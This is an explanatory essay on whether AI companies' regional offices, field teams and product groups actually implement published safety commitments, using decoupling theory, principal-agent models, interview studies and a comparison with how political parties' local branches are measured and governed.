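# Do AI companies' regional offices, field teams and product groups carry out safety commitments?

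## What counts as implementing a safety commitment?

AI companies publish safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will test, release, restrict or monitor their systems. Leaders and policy staff at head office write these promises and answer for them, but other people have to keep them, including engineers who ship a product, sales staff who install it for a bank or a ministry, managers of a branch abroad, and contractors who run tests. Outsiders can rarely see whether these people do so, because company reports and outside scorecards cover the firm as a whole, and there is little direct evidence about individual offices or teams. Anyone who wants to check first has to decide what counts as keeping a commitment.

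### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the US government. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a fuller text published that September, lists eight commitments. Companies would red-team their models (have people attack a model to find out what harm it can do), share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish what each new model can and cannot do, study risks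 to society, and build systems for problems such as climate change and cancer.

Sixteen organisations, including Chinese and Emirati ones, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

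Companies also publish usage policies, which are rules about what customers may do with a system. These get less attention than the frameworks but affect much more of a company's daily business, since every sale raises the question of how the buyer intends to use the system.

### Who has to act

The public texts bind companies but seldom mention specific parts of them. The September 2023 list names only one kind of in-house team, "trust and safety teams", which the signatories promise to empower. An auditor therefore has to work out what the commitments require of other parts of a company.

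Some terms help. A unit is any part of the company that must apply a policy it did not write. A regional office is a branch or subsidiary in one country or a group of countries. A field team consists of staff who sell, install or adapt the company's systems for customers, and a product group of the staff who build and release one product or model line. Companies divide the work differently, but a likely division looks like this:

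| Promise | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|
| Red-team before release | The product group that sets the launch date; testers inside and outside the company |
| Guard model weights | Security staff, and every unit whose people can reach the weights |
| Mark AI-generated images and audio | The product group that builds the feature |
| Publish a model's limits and proper uses | Head office writes the report; field teams explain it to customers |
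| Hold back a model above the risk threshold | Senior leaders decide; product groups and regional offices cancel their launches |
| Enforce the usage policy | The field team that signs the customer; staff who monitor accounts |

Contractors are relevant because they do some of the work companies have promised. If an outside firm red-teams a model in two rushed days, the company has a problem with its commitment even though none of its employees broke a rule.

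Some published documents describe safety roles below head office. In a response to the UK government ahead of its 2023 AI summit, Microsoft (2023) described "Responsible AI Division Leads and Champs" across its product groups, who work with vice-presidents and a central Office of Responsible AI. This is Microsoft's own account, and it concerns product groups rather than regional offices or field teams. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR excerpts, signatories define responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation, from the board down to "relevant operational teams".

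### One rule, step by step

Many of these promises require a pre-release review, a safety check that staff must finish before a model or feature reaches users. Suppose a product group adds a voice feature to a chat assistant, and the company's regional office in Brazil plans to launch it there. For the rule to hold in that office, eight things have to be in place: a written policy, a named owner, staff and budget, a local procedure, the review itself, the power to stop the release, a record, and correction afterwards.

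Problems with the written policy usually come from its definitions. If the policy covers only new models, the voice feature launches without review because it runs on a model that head office approved in the spring. If "release" means general availability, a pilot with ten thousand customers also goes unreviewed. Microsoft described two checks that would close part of this gap. A joint board with OpenAI reviews a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) before its first release or downstream deployment, and Microsoft then separately reviews how the model behaves inside a product.

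Someone also has to be responsible for the review. In the frameworks that METR quotes, the people responsible are mostly senior. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist. Amazon's evaluators are to report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice-president for the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Such people will certainly hear about a new flagship model, but they may not hear about a Brazilian voice launch unless someone in the regional office or the product group is responsible for telling them.

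*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the best account of what happens without such a person. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at large technology and consulting firms. These workers reported that some product teams treated ethical problems as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand over all the work, although only the product team knew the model well enough to do it. The interviews cover dealings with product groups, not regional offices, and concern fairness and responsible AI more than catastrophic risk. The study is good evidence of how implementation fails, but it can't show how often, partly because many of the people the researchers approached declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements.

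Whoever owns a safety commitment needs time and money to carry it out. The Seoul signatories promised "sufficient resources", but the UK government's text gives no figure. In practice, those resources would have to cover what one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees listed: money to collect a new dataset or relabel an old one, and time and staff to run an evaluation. Ethics workers without a budget sometimes asked the product team to pay from its project funds, which lets the team under review decide how much review it gets.

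Then the rule has to become a local procedure. In Brazil that means a form, a date in the release calendar, test prompts in Portuguese and a pass mark. The pass mark is easy to forget. When ethics workers showed engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often got no clear answer. Local procedure can also replace the central one. A director at a large company said in an interview that he had never needed to consult the fairness team, since each team had its own standards and launches went through review anyway. Ali and colleagues point out that academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, so it is unclear whether this system worked.

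A review can come too late to change much. Teams often consulted the ethics workers after training a model and shortly before deploying it. In the Brazilian case, a reviewer might also approve an untested Portuguese version because the English version passed its tests.

A reviewer who cannot delay a launch is only an adviser. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, and NVIDIA states in its own framework that separate risk teams can intervene in decisions about product launches. But a former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Because these two situations can look identical on paper, an auditor should ask for an example of a launch that a reviewer delayed.

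That request depends on records. Microsoft wrote that its teams prepare detailed documents for the joint board, and OpenAI has promised to record the decisions and reasoning of its internal safety advisory group. With good records, an auditor can calculate review coverage, the share of releases requiring a review that received one before launch. If the Brazilian office made twenty such releases and fifteen were reviewed in time, coverage is 75%. A review finished a week after launch counts as a miss. The total of twenty is hard to establish because it leaves out any unreviewed release that nobody logged, which makes the calculated coverage too high.

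Last comes correction, when someone fixes what the review found or deals with a review that never took place. OpenAI has promised to investigate reports that staff broke its framework and to take corrective action where it substantiates them. Failure here looks like a finding that stays open through one release after another. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors reported having made recommendations that nobody implemented. (That is the share of auditors with such an experience, not the share of recommendations that went nowhere, which could be far lower.)

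### Adopting a policy, carrying it out, and achieving its purpose

A company adopts a policy by writing and publishing it, and its units carry it out by doing the work in the steps above. A policy that is carried out may still fail to achieve its purpose. For example, the Brazilian office might complete its review on time and record it properly, but use test prompts that don't cover voice fraud, and its customers might then lose money to voice fraud. California's Senate Bill 53 lists adopting a policy and carrying it out as separate duties. In the passage that METR quotes, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

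Sociologists have studied the gap between adopting a policy and carrying it out for half a century. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, programmes and stated policies, from what its members do all day. They argued that many organisations let the two diverge, and called this decoupling. Here, decoupling means a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its members' conduct. An office that has not held a review for two years has decoupled, while missing one review in a bad week is only a lapse.

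Their article also lists symptoms of decoupling. Managers delegate work to professionals and stop looking at it, goals stay vague, and inspection becomes a ceremony. Nobody collects figures on results; hospitals, in their example, try to ignore cure rates. Meyer and Rowan were building a theory, illustrated mainly with schools and hospitals, and did not measure how common these symptoms were. They also thought that the people involved mostly acted in good faith and worked hard to make things work, so evidence of decoupling does not by itself show dishonesty. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, reached a compatible result in 17 multinational companies, where local responses that were not coordinated across the firm were sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without a plan.

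Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, members do not carry out the policy. In means–ends decoupling, they carry it out, but it has little to do with the intended result. Bromley and Powell considered the second kind more widespread and more consequential, because outside pressure for transparency pushes organisations to align their practices with their written policies. They wrote that it makes internal structures increasingly complex, keeps organisations in constant reform, and diverts resources from their core goals. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was a good candidate for means–ends decoupling because its outcomes are so hard to measure.

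An auditor can use review coverage to find policy–practice decoupling, but has to test the released product to find a means–ends gap, because a unit can reach 100% coverage with reviews that catch nothing. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its main procedures, and acknowledged that the review would "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

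### When a missed step is not a broken promise

A unit has broken a commitment if it did not do what the commitment required, and the commitment covered that unit, was in force at the time, and was clear enough to check. Many apparent breaches do not meet all of these conditions.

Some commitments are too vague to break. According to the excerpts in METR's comparison, xAI's framework outlines procedures that the company "may utilize", and Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share" information with governments if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk. A product group could do nothing under such wording and still comply, in which case the fault lies with head office's drafting.

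Other promises change. According to the UK government's text, the Seoul signatories kept the right to alter their approaches, provided that they publish the change and their reasons. A unit that follows a properly announced new version has kept the rule, even if outsiders dislike that version, and the people to question are those who rewrote it. If head office changes the rule without a public explanation, head office, not the unit, has breached the Seoul promise. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0, so an auditor has to judge each release by the text in force on the day.

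Some promises never applied to the unit in the first place. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* reproduces the July 2023 White House commitments. Where these mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful than the whole industry's frontier at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House's September text instead compares a new model with the company's own most advanced one. A company behind the leaders could therefore release its best model yet without red-teaming it under the July wording, but not under the September wording. Neither version covers a smaller, cheaper model, and the Seoul commitments apply only to frontier systems. A regional office that adapts last year's model for local schools could therefore skip every test without breaking any of these joint promises. It might still have broken an internal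 company rule, but an auditor would need that rule to establish this.

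## Why do offices and product groups depart from head-office policy?

A product group may launch a feature without the pre-release review that head office requires, even when the rule plainly covers the launch. The group's bonuses may depend on the launch date, or the chance of anyone noticing may be low. A local customer may want something the rule forbids, or the reviewer may have neither the time nor the power to object. The team may also honestly believe that the rule doesn't apply to it. The review record is missing in all of these cases, but the remedies differ. For instance, a heavier penalty does little to change the behavior of a team that thinks it is complying.

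Researchers have studied each of these causes, mostly in other kinds of company or among responsible-AI staff who deal with product groups. None of the research described here measures the regional offices or field teams of an AI developer.

### Rewards for sales and speed

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from one person but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and the model shows how this could happen.

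The same thing can happen to a product manager who divides her effort between launch work, t₁, and safety checking, t₂. Head office can count launches but has no good measure of checking, so it pays her a salary b plus a bonus a for each unit of launch work. Effort has a personal cost C, which depends only on the total. Her pay minus that cost is

a·t₁ + b − C(t₁ + t₂).

If she moves an hour from checking to launching, C stays the same and her pay rises. Even with a tiny bonus, she gains from every hour she moves, until she does no checking. Without a bonus, she gains nothing by moving hours, so if she is willing to work a normal week for her salary, she may as well divide her time as head office asks.

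The full model adds uncertainty. The employer sees only noisy signals of effort and sets a bonus rate for each signal, knowing that the employee will then choose whatever effort suits her best. It looks for the rates α that maximise

B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα,

where B is the employer's benefit from the work, r is the employee's dislike of risk, and Σ describes the noise in the signals. The last term is the cost of making her income depend partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that rewarding one task becomes less attractive as the other tasks competing for the same person's time become harder to measure. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of output and staff respond strongly to bonuses.

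Besides weakening the bonus, an employer can split the job. In the model, the employer does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with only one person responsible for each task. An AI company could apply this by paying its launch managers for launches and its reviewers a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat restrictions as a substitute for rewards. For an AI company, a restriction might be release software that blocks a feature until a reviewer approves it.

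The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, and managers do some checking without being paid for it. Still, ethics workers at technology firms gave Ali and colleagues a similar account. They said that leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind, and that companies judged product groups by headline figures such as revenue or monthly users, known as "North Star" metrics. Staff's promotions depended on these figures. One former intern worked on measures designed to make a platform safer by slowing it down. His team had to show that the company would lose more money without the measures than with them, and he did not see anyone produce such evidence while he was there.

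Another worker was once advised that a North Star metric for ethics "would have just changed everything". The teachers' case suggests some caution. If head office rewards the number of completed reviews, it will probably get more of them, but they may be shallower.

### Weak detection

A group may also skip a check because nobody is likely to find out. Let g be what the group gains by skipping it, p the chance of being caught, and F what the group loses if caught. The expected loss from skipping is pF, so a group that weighs only gains and losses will skip the check when g exceeds pF.

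Take g = 10 and F = 40 as illustrative values. Detection then has to exceed 10/40, or 25%, before the group has a reason to comply. If head office catches only 5% of skipped checks, the expected cost of skipping is 2, against a gain of 10. The required rate changes a good deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | g | F | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 40 | 25% |
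| Head office punishes five times as hard | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| The manager who decides bears a fifth of the loss | 10 | 8 | No rate is high enough |
| Early review, so that skipping it saves little time | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |

The third row may describe many companies. A scandal hurts the whole firm, while the manager who skipped the check keeps the bonus and may have changed teams by the time anyone investigates. Auditors must also both sample a release and notice that its review is missing. If they sample one release in five and notice a missing review half the time, the chance of detection, p, is only 10%.

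The solution in the fourth row is the least disruptive. People interviewed by Ali and colleagues described good experiences reviewing products at the idea stage, because the team could still change direction without delaying the launch.

This calculation assumes that the group knows the odds and is willing to break the rule, but many groups probably never think about it this way. Crilly and colleagues offer some evidence on when the chance to hide matters, though their study concerns outsiders catching a firm rather than head office catching a unit. They studied corporate social responsibility, mainly social and environmental policy, in firms matched by industry and size. Each matched set included at least one firm that carried out its policy and one that did so poorly. They scored every firm on four conditions and looked for combinations that went with each outcome.

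One condition was how easily firms in a sector could conceal what they did. To measure this, Crilly and colleagues asked campaigners, regulators and other outsiders to rate companies, then compared their ratings with those of Innovest, a rating agency with better data. Outsiders consistently rated banks and food companies higher than Innovest did. In mining and energy, interviewees knew little about what firms did outside their home countries.

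Three firms fitted the study's definition of evasive decoupling. They could hide inaction, and their managers saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk and disagreed about what it required. In all three, the responsible unit belonged to communications or corporate relations. But a food company and an energy company with similar chances to hide inaction carried out their policies consistently, because their managers thought they could gain from outsiders' trust. In the calculation, g was small or negative for them. Weak detection is dangerous mainly where a unit also wants to skip the check, so an auditor has reason to look at bonuses and launch targets before deciding which offices to inspect.

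### Conflicting local demands

A regional office has to satisfy both head office and the country it works in. In the earlier example of a Brazilian office launching a voice feature, head office might require a restriction that a large local customer has asked the office to remove, while a national regulator wants something different from both.

Kostova and Roth (2002), in *Adoption of an organizational practice by subsidiaries of multinational corporations*, studied how subsidiaries respond to pressure from both the host country and the parent company, which they call institutional duality. They collected data from 534 managers and 3,238 other employees at 104 locations of a multinational in ten countries. They expected a location's adoption of a practice to depend on the host country's institutions and on the location's relations with the rest of the company. They also specified when adoption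 would be ceremonial, meaning that a unit formally complies with a practice its staff do not believe in. The data generally supported their model.

This evidence covers individual sites, which is the right level, but it is more than twenty years old and doesn't concern AI. The design is still worth copying. All the locations belonged to one multinational, so differences in corporate policy are unlikely to explain the differences between them. The sample also included about six ordinary employees for every manager. An auditor who speaks only to the head of an office could easily miss ceremonial adoption, since the forms would be complete and the head would have good reason to say so.

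Crilly and colleagues found a less deliberate version, which they call emergent decoupling, in three other firms. Outsiders disagreed among themselves about what these companies owed society, as did managers, and individual units worked out their own answers. At a technology firm the researchers call SILICON, each region ran its own social responsibility work, and one regional head withdrew from a project with an education ministry, citing a lack of local acceptance. At another technology firm, an environmental campaigner who had visited its factories in China thought head-office staff didn't know enough about conditions there. The firm's middle managers had to apply the policy but often had no part in policy discussions or training.

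The study found three firms that seemed to be faking it and three that seemed to be muddling through. These counts don't show that half of all decoupling is deliberate, because the researchers chose the firms for contrast and four of the ten that fell short of full implementation fitted neither pattern. Although the study was about local behaviour, only 41 of its 169 interviews with executives were with people outside headquarters. Crilly and colleagues also acknowledge that their data can't establish cause.

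AI companies may also differ from the technology firms of 2005 to 2007, when Crilly and colleagues held their interviews. The researchers judged that outsiders were well informed about that sector, but few outsiders today can see whether an AI company's branch abroad ran its tests.

### Too little authority or time

Some units are willing to follow the policy but lack the support or staff to do so. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews five years of empirical research, and nearly all of the papers it covers mention that responsible-AI work lacks organisational support compared with building and deploying systems. The review also links short staffing to burnout, because people take on work beyond their formal roles. Start-ups have more trouble than large technology companies, which can afford dedicated teams.

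Ali and colleagues describe the effects of too little time and money in enough detail to be convincing, even though the responsible-AI staff they interviewed have an interest in larger budgets. Workers who could not require a change had to persuade people to make it. One looked for the most influential person on a team before presenting results. Another rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help engineers make a better product. Such workers engaged most with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed, so review that depends on persuasion is likely to be least thorough in the groups that need it most.

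Those relationships also break easily. The intern mentioned earlier had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. When Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their company. A team that product managers have never heard of can't review much of their work, though six replies from personal contacts are very weak evidence of how common this is.

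*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) surveyed and interviewed product managers about generative AI. The managers described uncertainty, scattered responsibility and a lack of incentives. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that a manager took a given responsible-AI action were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high as where none of the beneficial working conditions in the study held. Where the company had responsible-AI principles, the odds ranged from 1.83 times as high for data privacy to 7.06 times as high for training.

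These figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. If 20% of managers without committed leaders took an action, an odds ratio of 4.42 would mean that about 52% of managers with committed leaders took it, not 88%. The survey can't show that leaders caused the difference, since conscientious managers may choose to work for committed leaders. But it does suggest that published principles may have more practical value than their critics think.

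A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that had introduced mandatory procedures instead of relying on persuasion. Product teams there had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". The interviewees mostly liked this. They thought a checklist would bring a product to the attention of someone who could fix it, though they did not expect the checklist itself to fix anything.

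### Honest disagreement about the rule

A product group may read a head-office rule differently from the people who wrote it, even if the rule seems clear to them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is based on research inside one technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI (RAI) processes. The researchers observed three governance-team meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance-team member and a data scientist. They also interviewed two of the governance team's champions and three data scientists. They had expected to refine the organisation's tools, but concluded that disconnection and resistance among the tools' intended users was the more pressing problem.

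The phrase in the title is a claim about whose work a policy covers, and such claims are sometimes correct. A data scientist who forecasts demand for warehouse space, for example, might reasonably doubt that a policy about harm to users applies to her. The study covers a single organisation, and its findings come with a warning against generalising.

Senior managers can disagree too. Crilly and colleagues asked executives what their company's responsibility was and scored the answers from 1, for obeying the law and serving shareholders, to 3, for helping to solve society's problems. The answers varied widely within six of the 17 firms. Three firms whose managers strongly agreed implemented their policies consistently, even though outsiders had no settled view of what to demand. But agreement isn't always enough. Executives at one mining or oil company agreed on a narrow view of their duties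 and spent little on carrying out the policy.

When a team says "we thought it didn't apply," an auditor can check whether the team asked for a ruling before the launch. Teams that are honestly confused should also sometimes send products to review unnecessarily, so if every misreading in an office permits a launch, confusion is probably not the whole explanation.

### When local discretion improves safety

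The people who depart from a policy may know more about the risk than the people who wrote it, so a departure isn't always something to correct. A reviewer in São Paulo is more likely than one in San Francisco to recognise a Brazilian payment scam, and a product group usually understands its own model better than anyone else. Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worried that regulation could go wrong in this way. For example, a rule requiring every platform to collect demographic information about its users could make matters worse.

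Central review also has limited capacity. The director who had never consulted his company's fairness team told the interviewer that small teams could not "keep on auditing the entirety of products". His division's record does not support leaving standards to local teams, but he was probably right about the workload. If a company sends every minor change to a central team, long queues will form and staff will look for ways around them.

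The best evidence for discretion in Crilly and colleagues' study is a bank that carried out its policy consistently while using local committees to adapt its practices to the people affected. A single unit, linked to all the bank's core business functions, was responsible for the policy, so local staff were adapting a shared policy rather than inventing their own. Crilly and colleagues thought that some outsiders might welcome local improvisation even in the firms that muddled through.

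Head office can get much of this benefit by stating which parts of a rule are fixed and which an office may adapt. The Brazilian office might be allowed to choose its own test prompts but not to skip the test. It would record each change and send the record to head office. If the local prompts catch more fraud, other offices can use them.

Without such a record, it is hard to tell whether a unit departed from policy out of good judgement or convenience. The regional head at SILICON may have been right that the education project lacked local acceptance, or may simply not have wanted it. A unit's safety reasons are easier to believe when it gave something up by departing from policy. For example, an office that delays its own launch to run an extra test is more believable than one that drops a test and launches early.

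The argument for local discretion is also stronger for some commitments than for others. Fraud, slang and customer habits differ from country to country, so local staff should have a say in how to test for them. But the theft of model weights does comparable damage whichever office they are stolen from, and knowledge of the local market does not make a model that can help someone build a weapon any safer.

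## How do political parties' local branches differ from a firm's offices?

A company's head office can decide how much of a safety rule its branches may adapt, but a political party's national leaders often lack that control because the people who run a county committee don't work for them. Political scientists have spent decades studying these local branches and counting their offices, staff, money and activity. AI companies' branches have no comparable record, so the methods are worth borrowing, though the same figure can mean different things for a party branch and a company office. The evidence here comes from political parties, mostly American ones, not AI companies.

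### Measuring whether a party exists on the ground

A party can have a famous leader and millions of voters but nobody working for it in a particular county. *The Organizational Structure of State Parties* (Roscoe, 2025) lists the usual indicators of a working branch: a full set of officers, a campaign headquarters, a telephone listing and paid staff. These show a branch's capacity, or what it could do. Researchers also ask about its activity, such as raising money, recruiting candidates and getting supporters to the polls.

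Cornelius Cotter, James Gibson, John Bibby and Robert Huckshorn measured state and local parties in the Party Transformation Study. They reported their results in papers in 1983 and 1985 and a book in 1984. *State Party Organizations, 1960-1980* (Cotter 1992) describes the state-level data. The researchers picked 27 states non-randomly, to get as much variety as possible in political conditions and party strength, and interviewed the current chair and executive director of each party there. They also sent questionnaires to former chairs going back to 1960, and to current chairs in the other states. The questions covered the party's headquarters, budgets in election and non-election years, sources of money, services, and dealings with the national committee above it and the county parties below. *Local Political Parties in an Age of Change* (Frendreis and Gitelson 1993) reports that the team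 also set out to record the structure and activities of local parties across the country in 1980.

Other researchers widely used the measures of party organisational strength built from the answers. A combined measure lets researchers compare a branch that has an office but few volunteers with one that has volunteers but no office.

The Study found that American parties were surviving, although many commentators at the time thought they were dying. *Dimensions of State Political Party Organizations* (Morehouse 1994) summarises the state results: budgets had grown over the twenty years, and more than 90% of the parties had either a full-time chair or an executive director. Frendreis and Gitelson report that county parties stayed highly active even in years without an election. Their activity did not depend on how strong the state party was, although state parties gave them substantial help.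 This may be the most useful result for anyone studying branches, because a well-staffed centre is therefore poor evidence of how active the offices below it are.

Stronger party organisations tend to win more, but the link is loose enough that even a party can't assume a busy branch is achieving much. Outside the South, the relative strength of Democratic state parties correlated at 0.46 with Democratic success in elections for governor, so organisation accounts statistically for about a fifth of the variation in results. *The conditional effect of local party organization activity on federal election outcomes* draws on a more recent survey of county chairs. More active local parties had better results in federal races only in counties where the party's presidential candidate had fallen well short in the previous election, and there was no such relationship in competitive counties.

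### What the surveys miss

Appleton and Ward (1995), in *Measuring Party Organization in the United States*, objected that the Study's survey method suited some purposes better than others. They proposed using state parties' archives instead, tried this with three parties, and linked the data to the Study's framework. Other researchers have had difficulties with surveys, which suggests why documents might help.

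People may overstate what they do. Morehouse reported that party leaders often told researchers they were actively recruiting candidates, while the share of congressional and state legislative races that were contested was falling. She took this as a sign that the recruiting was ineffective, though some leaders may also have exaggerated. Election returns provide a check that doesn't rely on anyone's memory or honesty.

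Some party figures are also missing. In *Changes in State Party Organization 1960–1980*, Cotter, Bibby and colleagues (1980) sought annual budget and staff figures for 100 state parties over 21 years, a total of 2,100 of each. They found 964 budgets and 1,000 staff counts, and published a note asking other researchers for more.

The weakest branches may not answer surveys at all. Davis and Kurlowski (2017), in *Campaign Inc*, contacted all 100 state parties in 2013 and heard from 32. Of those, 96% had a salaried executive director, and the researchers suspected that having one made a party better able to answer. Fisher, in *Small Kingdoms and Crumbling Organizations*, surveyed local parties in 60 English constituencies. Half responded, and some wrote to say that they could not trace fairly simple information. Membership varied widely among the parties that did respond. In 1993 one Conservative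 association had six members and another had 3,345, so the average of 967 would give a poor idea of either.

The parties Davis and Kurlowski studied also changed size with the election calendar, averaging about 37 full-time staff in an election year and six in other years. Frendreis and Gitelson point out that all three rounds of data using the Study's measures came from presidential election years (1980, 1984 and 1992). An auditor who visits an AI company's office only in the month before a large launch would likewise not see how it operates at other times.

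But relying on documents introduces its own bias. In *Political Parties*, Janda scored parties around the world on how well they kept records, using published work about them. He noticed a tendency to give a party a low score when that work did not discuss its record-keeping. Similarly, a gap in an archive can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody recorded what did.

A powerful party doesn't need an impressive office either. Davis and Kurlowski retell a party worker's account of visiting an office of the Democratic Party in Cook County, which includes Chicago. The party there was one of the most famous political machines in the country, but its entire office staff was one elderly woman answering the telephone.

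### Two current measures

Researchers can avoid these problems by asking outsiders instead of the parties. *Party Organizations Around the Globe* (Düpont, Kavasoglu and colleagues, 2021) describes V-Party, a dataset for which 665 experts rated parties in 168 countries at elections from 1970 to 2019. The experts rate how widely a party keeps permanent local offices outside election campaigns, from 0 (none) to 4 (in all or almost all municipalities). They also rate how widely its activists and staff are permanently active in local communities, and how strong its ties are to prominent social organisations. Typically at least four experts rate each party at each election, and a statistical model combines their ratings.

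Düpont and colleagues then put the three ratings on a common scale and add them with equal weight. A party that is one standard deviation below average for offices, one above for activists and average for ties gets −1 + 1 + 0 = 0, the same total as a party that is average on everything. Adding the ratings makes sense if activists can do some of the work of an office. It is much less clear whether a large safety budget can make up for a missing reviewer.

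V-Party scores each party as a whole, so its data can't show which towns have no party office. Scorecards that rate each AI company as a single unit are limited in the same way.

Roscoe instead coded the charters of all 100 state parties and the state laws that govern them, using Anthropic's language model Claude 4 after calibrating it on a dozen charters he had coded himself. He found county committees in the rules of 88 parties and precinct committees, which cover the smallest voting districts, in the rules of 55. But a committee can appear in a charter and never meet. V-Party's question about who chooses parliamentary candidates deals with the same gap between rules and conduct. Düpont and colleagues note that party leaders often bypass lower levels whatever the rules require.

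### Stratarchies and franchises

In 1964 Samuel Eldersveld, who studied the parties in Detroit and the surrounding county, gave the name "stratarchy" to an organisation in which each level keeps its own authority, so the top cannot simply command the bottom. National, state and local party committees cooperate when it suits them.

Political scientists have argued about how well this describes American parties. The authors of the Party Transformation Study thought that the levels were far more integrated than Eldersveld had claimed, though still not a strict hierarchy. Lawson, Pomper and Moakley, who examined 25 communities in New Jersey in 1986, sided with Eldersveld. Frendreis and Gitelson give more weight to the Study because its sample was much broader, but they allow that the parties may simply have changed between the 1960s and the 1980s. (Frendreis had also worked with one of the Study's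 authors on follow-up research, so he was not a neutral judge.)

A recent survey supports Eldersveld at the national level and, to some extent, the Study at the state level. Shea and Jacobs (2025), in *Did the Democratic Party Abandon Rural America?*, contacted 6,158 local party officials, mostly county chairs, and received 871 completed responses. In the survey, 86% of Democrats and just over 70% of Republicans said they operated independently of the national party with minimal coordination. Elsewhere, the paper gives a figure of 91% for rural Democrats. Ties to state parties were closer. Only 15% to 19% of each group reported minimal coordination with them, and around a third reported strong coordination. The response rate was 14%, so the survey may overrepresent chairs with complaints.

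One local party member said that national leaders wanted local parties to carry out the plan, but "we're never in the room when the plan is written." Shea and Jacobs argue that in a stratarchy the national party can let rural committees wither by spending its money elsewhere, without ever deciding to abandon them. An AI company's head office could let safety work in a distant office wither in the same way, without any record of a decision.

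Kenneth Carty's *Parties as Franchise Systems* (2004) instead compares parties to franchises. In a fast-food chain, the centre owns the brand, designs the product and pays for national advertising, while the owner of each outlet hires the staff and serves the customers. Similarly, Carty argued, a party's centre supplies the leader, the programme and the name, while the local association finds candidates and volunteers. *Election Finance Law and Party* quotes his view that party documents serve as a contract setting out this bargain. It also quotes a blunter version by Carty and William Cross, in which the politicians in office control policy in Canadian parties and the local members control personnel.

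The franchise idea suggests that an outsider can look for which decisions each side has agreed to leave to the other. But Carty based his account of Canadian parties largely on their constitutions and other documents. *Stratarchical Party Organization and Party Finance in Canada* (2011) traces financial flows within the four major parties from 2004 to 2007 and finds that they only partly fit his account.

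### Comparing a party branch with a company office

A company's head office appoints the heads of its regional offices and can dismiss them. In American parties, selection mostly runs from the bottom up. Roscoe found that local committees generally select the members of the state committee, and that state parties select the members of the national committee. A national chair may therefore owe the position indirectly to county chairs.

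Outside the United States, dues-paying members or their committees usually also choose the party's candidates, most often at local or regional level, according to Leon Epstein's chapter in Margolis and Green's *Machine Politics, Sound Bites, and Nostalgia* (1993). American law gives the choice to voters in primary elections. Either way, the party's head office doesn't control the choice of candidates as a company's head office controls hiring.

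Many party workers are also unpaid. Only 35% of the state chairs in Davis and Kurlowski's sample were paid a salary, and most of the rural Democratic chairs in Shea and Jacobs' survey ran their committees on less than $5,000 a year. A party can't cut a volunteer's pay for ignoring an instruction, and its volunteers may not think like the voters they talk to.

Ryan Enos and Eitan Hersh studied this problem in *Party Activists as Campaign Advertisers* (2015). They surveyed people working on Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, with the campaign's cooperation. The workers who spoke to swing voters held more extreme views than those voters, cared about different issues and misunderstood the voters' priorities. Enos and Hersh found little evidence that the campaign was able to correct for this, despite its reputation as the best at contacting voters directly.

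A company can choose its field team more carefully than a party can, and can pay people to stick to an approved message, but it may still have a version of the same problem. A salesperson who took the job because she believes in the product might tell a hospital less about a model's limits than the staff who documented them would.

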